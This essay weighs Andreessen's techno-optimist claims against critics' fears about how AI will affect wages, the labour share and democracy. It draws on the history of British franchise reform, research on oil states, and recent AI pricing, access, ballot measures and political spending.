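Cheaper AI also affects people differently as customers and as workers. A bookkeeper pays less for an AI system that does her accounts, but her clients can buy it at the lower price too, which limits what they will pay her. She comes out ahead only if the other things she buys get cheaper faster than her wage falls, and cheaper AI may not lower her rent.

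AI developers do compete with one another. In data Epoch AI published in May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another on its capabilities index. The best models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China were roughly eight to ten points behind the leader. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

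The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months on a furniture-assembly test in September. Even so, a company that charged far too much for an ordinary task would soon face a cheap substitute. This supports Andreessen's view that competition can restrain AI companies' prices, but not his view that people will keep their jobs.

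Access has also spread quickly. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users the following month. Both companies offer free versions, as one would expect if sellers want the largest possible market. A free chatbot can give a person without an income advice and tutoring, but she still has to pay for food and housing.

Anthropic's handling of its strongest model that spring is a partial exception. In April 2026 Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

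The April decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a mass market, and that outsiders then depend on the developer to decide who gets access. It isn't evidence that companies hoard AI for profit, because Anthropic gave a safety reason and restricted access for only about two months. The June release fits Andreessen's account better, though the public version had limits. Neither decision shows what sellers do about people who can't pay.

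The labor share shows more directly who receives the income. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that the share was already falling fast before the AI boom, so AI can't have caused the whole decline. He expects AI to speed it up, partly because spending on data centers, which employ very few people for the capital they use, is crowding out housing and factories. This effect is separate from machines replacing workers.

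Pay can rise even as labor's share of national income falls. If national income doubled while labor's share fell from 60% to 54%, workers' total income would rise by 80%. Krugman doesn't expect mass unemployment, but he expects wages to grow more slowly and thinks they could fall after adjusting for inflation. People would then keep their jobs, but more of the gains from AI would go to owners of capital.

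## Does political voice depend on labor?

Voters can change how an economy divides its gains through taxes, public services and labor law. Critics of techno-optimism fear this power would fade once owners and rulers no longer needed voters' work. The history of voting rights partly tests this fear, because elites who already held power had to decide whether to share it.

### How the vote was won

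Before 1832, at most 3% of the English population could vote. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although its members could expect poorer voters to tax the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elite did this to prevent a revolution. The elite could have offered the poor money instead, but the poor had reason to doubt that the payments would continue once the threat of revolution had passed. The vote made the promise of redistribution believable because it let the poor set taxes themselves.

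In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite extends the vote when the poor can rarely threaten a revolution, and pays them instead when they can threaten one often. Suppose the poor can threaten a revolution in one year out of ten, and the elite pays each of them 20 in those years and nothing in the others. The payments average 2 a year, whereas a democracy could pay 20 every year. If the poor could threaten a revolution in nine years out of ten, the payments would average 18, and the elite might keep the peace without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

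If this is right, people who expect to lose their leverage should prefer lasting rights over payments. But the model assumes that once the poor have the vote, nobody takes it away. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by arguing that excluding people becomes harder after they have formed parties. Automated policing could make it easier.

The British record fits the theory fairly well. Riots preceded the reforms, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. The theory does not cover British women's suffrage, which Acemoglu and Robinson attribute mostly to changing attitudes, since the suffragettes did not seriously threaten revolution.

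In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck tested the theory on the first of these reforms. In August 1830 farm laborers in Kent began the Swing riots, burning farm buildings and smashing threshing machines, and the riots spread across much of southern and eastern England. Most of the riots happened between two general elections, the second of which was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 riots were within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each additional riot was associated with a 0.47 percentage point rise in the share of seats won by the Whigs and their allies, who supported reform. That share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%, and by this estimate the riots account for about 5 of the 14 points.

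Riots could have been more common in places that were already turning toward or away from the Whigs. Aidt and Franck therefore also predicted the number of riots from each constituency's travel distance to Sevenoaks, where the riots began. The estimated effect was then about five times as large, enough to explain the whole rise. The riots did not predict the result of the earlier election, which suggests that the affected places were not already different.

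Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, disputes the larger estimate. He argues that it results from ignoring how the riots' effect varied with their location and number. In his view, the evidence does not show that the riots were instrumental in passing the reform or that fear of revolution influenced the voters.

Even if Aidt and Franck are right, the Swing riots are an awkward example of labor leverage. The rioters were landless workers whose position was getting worse, partly because farmers were using machines. They put pressure on voters by destroying property, not by withholding work. Troops eventually suppressed them, and they didn't get the vote, which went mainly to people with more property.

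The history of industrial workers is better evidence for the critics. In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) collected data on the social makeup of opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. They found that movements dominated by industrial workers led to democracy more often than other movements did, and that democracy was clearly more likely after them than without any mass protest. The link held when they accounted for other explanations, but the evidence for middle-class movements was mixed.

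Protests led by peasants rarely brought democratic reform, according to a research summary on the Peace Research Institute Oslo's website. Yet rulers needed peasants to grow food. Work seems to give people a political voice only if they can also organize, which is easier in a factory or a city than on scattered farms.

### Reasons elites had of their own

Lizzeri and Persico's *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) shows that an elite might extend the vote even when the people without it pose no threat. When few people vote, a politician can win by giving favors to those who might change sides. With £1,000 to spend, he can offer £20 a vote if he needs 50 votes, but only four shillings if he needs 5,000. A sewer or a clean water supply benefits everyone however many people vote, so a larger electorate makes public works a better way to win. Members of the elite who were not receiving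 favors could therefore gain from letting more people vote.

Britain's growing cities badly needed public works. In the 1830s life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years, and cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831 and 1832. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, much of it for sewers, water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell from a peak of 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the elite was buying off the poor, at least before the 1890s. Lizzeri and Persico regard their explanation as complementary to the one based on fear of revolution.

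Lizzeri and Persico's account gives the techno-optimist view some support, because rich people who want competent government could have reasons to keep a broad electorate after they stop needing workers. Those reasons may weaken, however, if the rich can buy clean water, security and medicine privately. They also suggest that industrialists supported reform to get public schools and a more educated workforce, and full automation would remove that motive.

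In *Democratizing from Within*, Basu, Boix and colleagues (2022) used members of Parliament's votes on about 300 franchise proposals between 1830 and 1918 to estimate what percentage of men each member wanted to enfranchise. For most of the period, Liberals, who could expect new voters to support them, preferred a figure more than 50 percentage points higher than Conservatives did. Members from the most unequal constituencies preferred a figure 10 to 20 points lower than members from the most equal ones. Basu and colleagues conclude that better public services were a result of the wider vote, not the reason for it.

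They also find that the First World War seems to have persuaded reluctant Conservatives to accept votes for all men. That supports the critics, since the war depended on mass service. But party competition and inequality were also important, so labor leverage was at most one of several causes. If AI made incomes much more unequal, the rich would have more to fear from voters even if the government still needed workers.

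### Three hundred years of rising wages

Andreessen claims in the manifesto that technology drives wages up and that "300 years of history" prove it. British workers are far richer than they were 300 years ago, but the gains took decades to reach them. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages began to keep pace with productivity around the middle of the nineteenth century, so someone who started work in 1780 could have gone a whole career without much of a raise.

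*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) examines the cotton weavers, whose real wages did not rise for decades although cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. The weavers benefited at first, because spinning machines made their yarn cheaper. Then factories installed power looms, and the handloom weavers' wages and working conditions deteriorated. David Ricardo had believed machines would necessarily benefit workers, but he changed his mind when he saw what happened to the weavers, according to the MIT Stone Center's (2026) summary of the study. Andreessen relies on Ricardo's earlier principle of comparative advantage and leaves out this later doubt.

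Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks for people or enough hiring in related industries. They add that wages are unlikely to rise when workers cannot push for a share of the gains. Political reform helped British workers push for that share. After the 1867 reform, Parliament recognized trade unions and legalized strikes, and between 1906 and 1914 it introduced minimum wages, pensions and unemployment insurance.

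Politics can explain only part of the rise in wages, because wages had started to catch up before 1867, while most working men still could not vote and unions had little legal protection. New work, such as jobs on the railways, must have contributed. Unions and the vote probably did more to secure and extend the gains than to start them. Under full automation, neither new work nor strikes could raise or secure wages.

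Workers may also lose their bargaining power well before full automation. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* (2026) argues that AI could eliminate office jobs before the people in them begin to see themselves as a group with common interests. Software engineers have rarely belonged to unions, and some now proudly call themselves managers of AI. The article proposes that displaced workers own part of the capital that replaces them.

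### Democracy in an automated economy

The political scientist Carles Boix applies this history to AI in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021). He starts from the idea that people accept democracy when losing an election would harm them less than suppressing their opponents would. Twentieth-century factories made democracy easier to accept because they employed many semi-skilled workers at rising wages. Incomes became more equal, so the rich had less reason to fear redistribution. Businesses also gained from public spending on health and education because it gave them better workers.

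If AI firms need only a fraction of the labor force, Boix expects them to resist paying for such programs. Voters without good jobs may stop asking for training and demand money instead. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks AI could make repression cheaper, and he expects this to help already authoritarian governments most.

Boix still considers a full democratic crisis unlikely in rich countries. Of the 69 democracies that broke down between 1800 and 2007, none had an income per head above $10,000. Wealthy people may tolerate taxes more easily because an extra dollar matters less to them. Elections also push politicians to deal with economic problems before they become dangerous, a process he calls "re-equilibration".

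This record is reassuring, but all of those rich democracies also needed their workers. It cannot show whether wealth would protect democracy by itself.

Boix also expects AI to make wealth easier to move across borders. Owners who can move their assets have less to fear from an election, so they have less reason to oppose democracy. But a vote is worth less if the majority cannot tax the country's main source of income, because an elected government might then have little to distribute.

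### What oil states show

Oil states come closest to having wealth without depending on their citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East. He found at least tentative support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax little and spend generously, which reduces the demand for democracy. They can also pay for larger security forces. Finally, oil wealth can grow without moving people into the industrial and service jobs where they might organize.

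In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil countries might have been autocratic for other reasons. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil. They used data going back to 1800 to see whether countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and compared these countries with similar ones that had few resources. They found no general tendency toward dictatorship, and in some tests resource reliance was associated with more democracy.

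Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the long period hides a change in who received the money. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments took control of their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980 onward. This finding makes the critics' case more plausible, but it rests on a few decades in which many other things also changed.

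Citizens of Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates pay no income tax on their wages, receive generous public services and often hold government jobs, but they have little say over who rules them. Kuwaitis long had the most influential elected parliament in the Gulf, but their prosperity gave them no way to stop the emir when he dissolved it in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

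The Gulf also shows that an economy can depend on workers who have no political voice. Foreigners make up close to nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the Emirates and do most of the work. They cannot vote, and a worker who makes trouble can lose the right to stay. Labor gives people leverage only if the state finds them hard to replace or remove.

Norway, by contrast, was a democracy long before it had oil wealth. All men could vote by 1898 and all women by 1913, and drillers found the country's first great oil field in 1969. By then Norway had strong parties, unions and courts that could hold the government to account for the money. Its history shows that a democracy can survive a large income from something other than work. But Norway still needed and taxed its workers, so its history doesn't show that a democracy could do without them.

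Most research on oil is about why dictatorships fail to become democracies, but AI would also arrive in countries that have been democratic for generations. In this respect the United States is more like Norway than Qatar. AI income would also usually go first to private companies, so the government would have to tax it before spending it. A state that owns an oil field receives the income directly, and nobody can move the field abroad.

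Other differences make AI more worrying than oil. As Drago and Laine point out, AI could replace even the people an oil state still needs. Full automation would also make most people's skills less useful, which an oil boom does not do. Their comparison with a rentier state is therefore better for understanding what governments would be tempted to do than for predicting what established democracies will do.

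### Voters who do not work

Many people already have a political voice without a job. According to an editor's note in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (Bruenig, 2026), most Americans are not employed at any given time, because they are children, retired, caring for someone or otherwise out of work. Bruenig argues that countries already know how to support such people, through unemployment benefits, child allowances, public health care and education. Americans move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year, so he sees AI as a new cause of a familiar problem. He would fund the support through taxes and more public ownership of wealth.

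Bruenig is writing about income, but his example also bears on politics. Retired Americans vote at high rates, and politicians are wary of cutting their pensions, even though few retirees could strike. This suggests that political voice doesn't come only from a person's current work.

The example is weaker than it appears because children account for much of the majority without jobs, and most Americans old enough to vote do work. Workers, who have parents and children and expect to retire, also have reasons to protect people without jobs. Nobody has yet seen what happens to a welfare state when hardly anyone has a job.

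American voters also used their power against the AI industry in November 2026, without needing to strike. By CNBC's count, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and they sided against the data centers in nearly every one (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). According to *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

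These voters could withhold land, power and permission to build, which AI companies will still need however few workers they employ. This leverage could survive full automation where the law gives residents a say. It would be less useful for getting an income, because a town that blocks a data center receives no share of the profits from one built elsewhere.

Critics can reply that people won all of these rights while governments and employers depended on them. The forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* adds that industry brought workers together in cities, where they could organize. It warns against assuming that institutions from that period would work the same way if power were distributed very differently. Courts, parties and local votes constrain a government only if officials obey them, and officials may obey partly because they fear what the public could do.

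This is a good reason not to take the ballot measures as proof that voters would keep their power. But rights can outlast the conditions that produced them. People come to expect their rights, parties compete for the votes those rights create, and politicians who ignore them risk losing office. The critics have to explain who would take the rights away and how, which is easier for a state with automated police than for one that has only lost its tax revenue from wages.

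### Markets and political power

Many supporters of free markets have expected them to spread political freedom as well as wealth. Drawing largely on Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek, they argue that people who don't depend on the state for jobs or credit are freer to oppose it. But in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) found that economic opening was often followed by more repression. He says this happened in about half of all autocracies, including Mexico, Malaysia and Senegal, and he estimates statistically that it happened in most of the dictatorships that liberalized.

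Kaire explains this by the dictator's need to keep party officials and generals on his side. Free markets can create rich outsiders who threaten these insiders, so the dictator cracks down on the opposition to reassure the insiders. Where they are weak, he has less need to crack down. Kaire suspects that AI could help China's leader, Xi Jinping, in another way, by creating a new business elite that depends on him personally. Kaire's findings count against relying on markets to end dictatorship, though they don't show that markets cause it.

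In democracies, owners can turn wealth into influence by paying for campaigns. Boix reports that the richest 0.01% of American households gave 10–15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012. They gave about as much as trade unions in the 1980s and four times as much by 2012. He worries that AI's owners could use political donations to block rivals and drown out the majority, which would weaken the elections that, in his argument, keep democracy stable.

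In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, along with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers, had committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a network of political groups formed to support candidates friendly to the AI industry in the 2026 midterms. The pledge is in tension with Andreessen's description of techno-optimism as a material philosophy and not a political one. Investors who expected competition alone to settle how society uses AI would have less reason to spend so much to influence who writes the rules. The pledge doesn't prove that money can buy an election, though, and people with other views on AI can raise money too.
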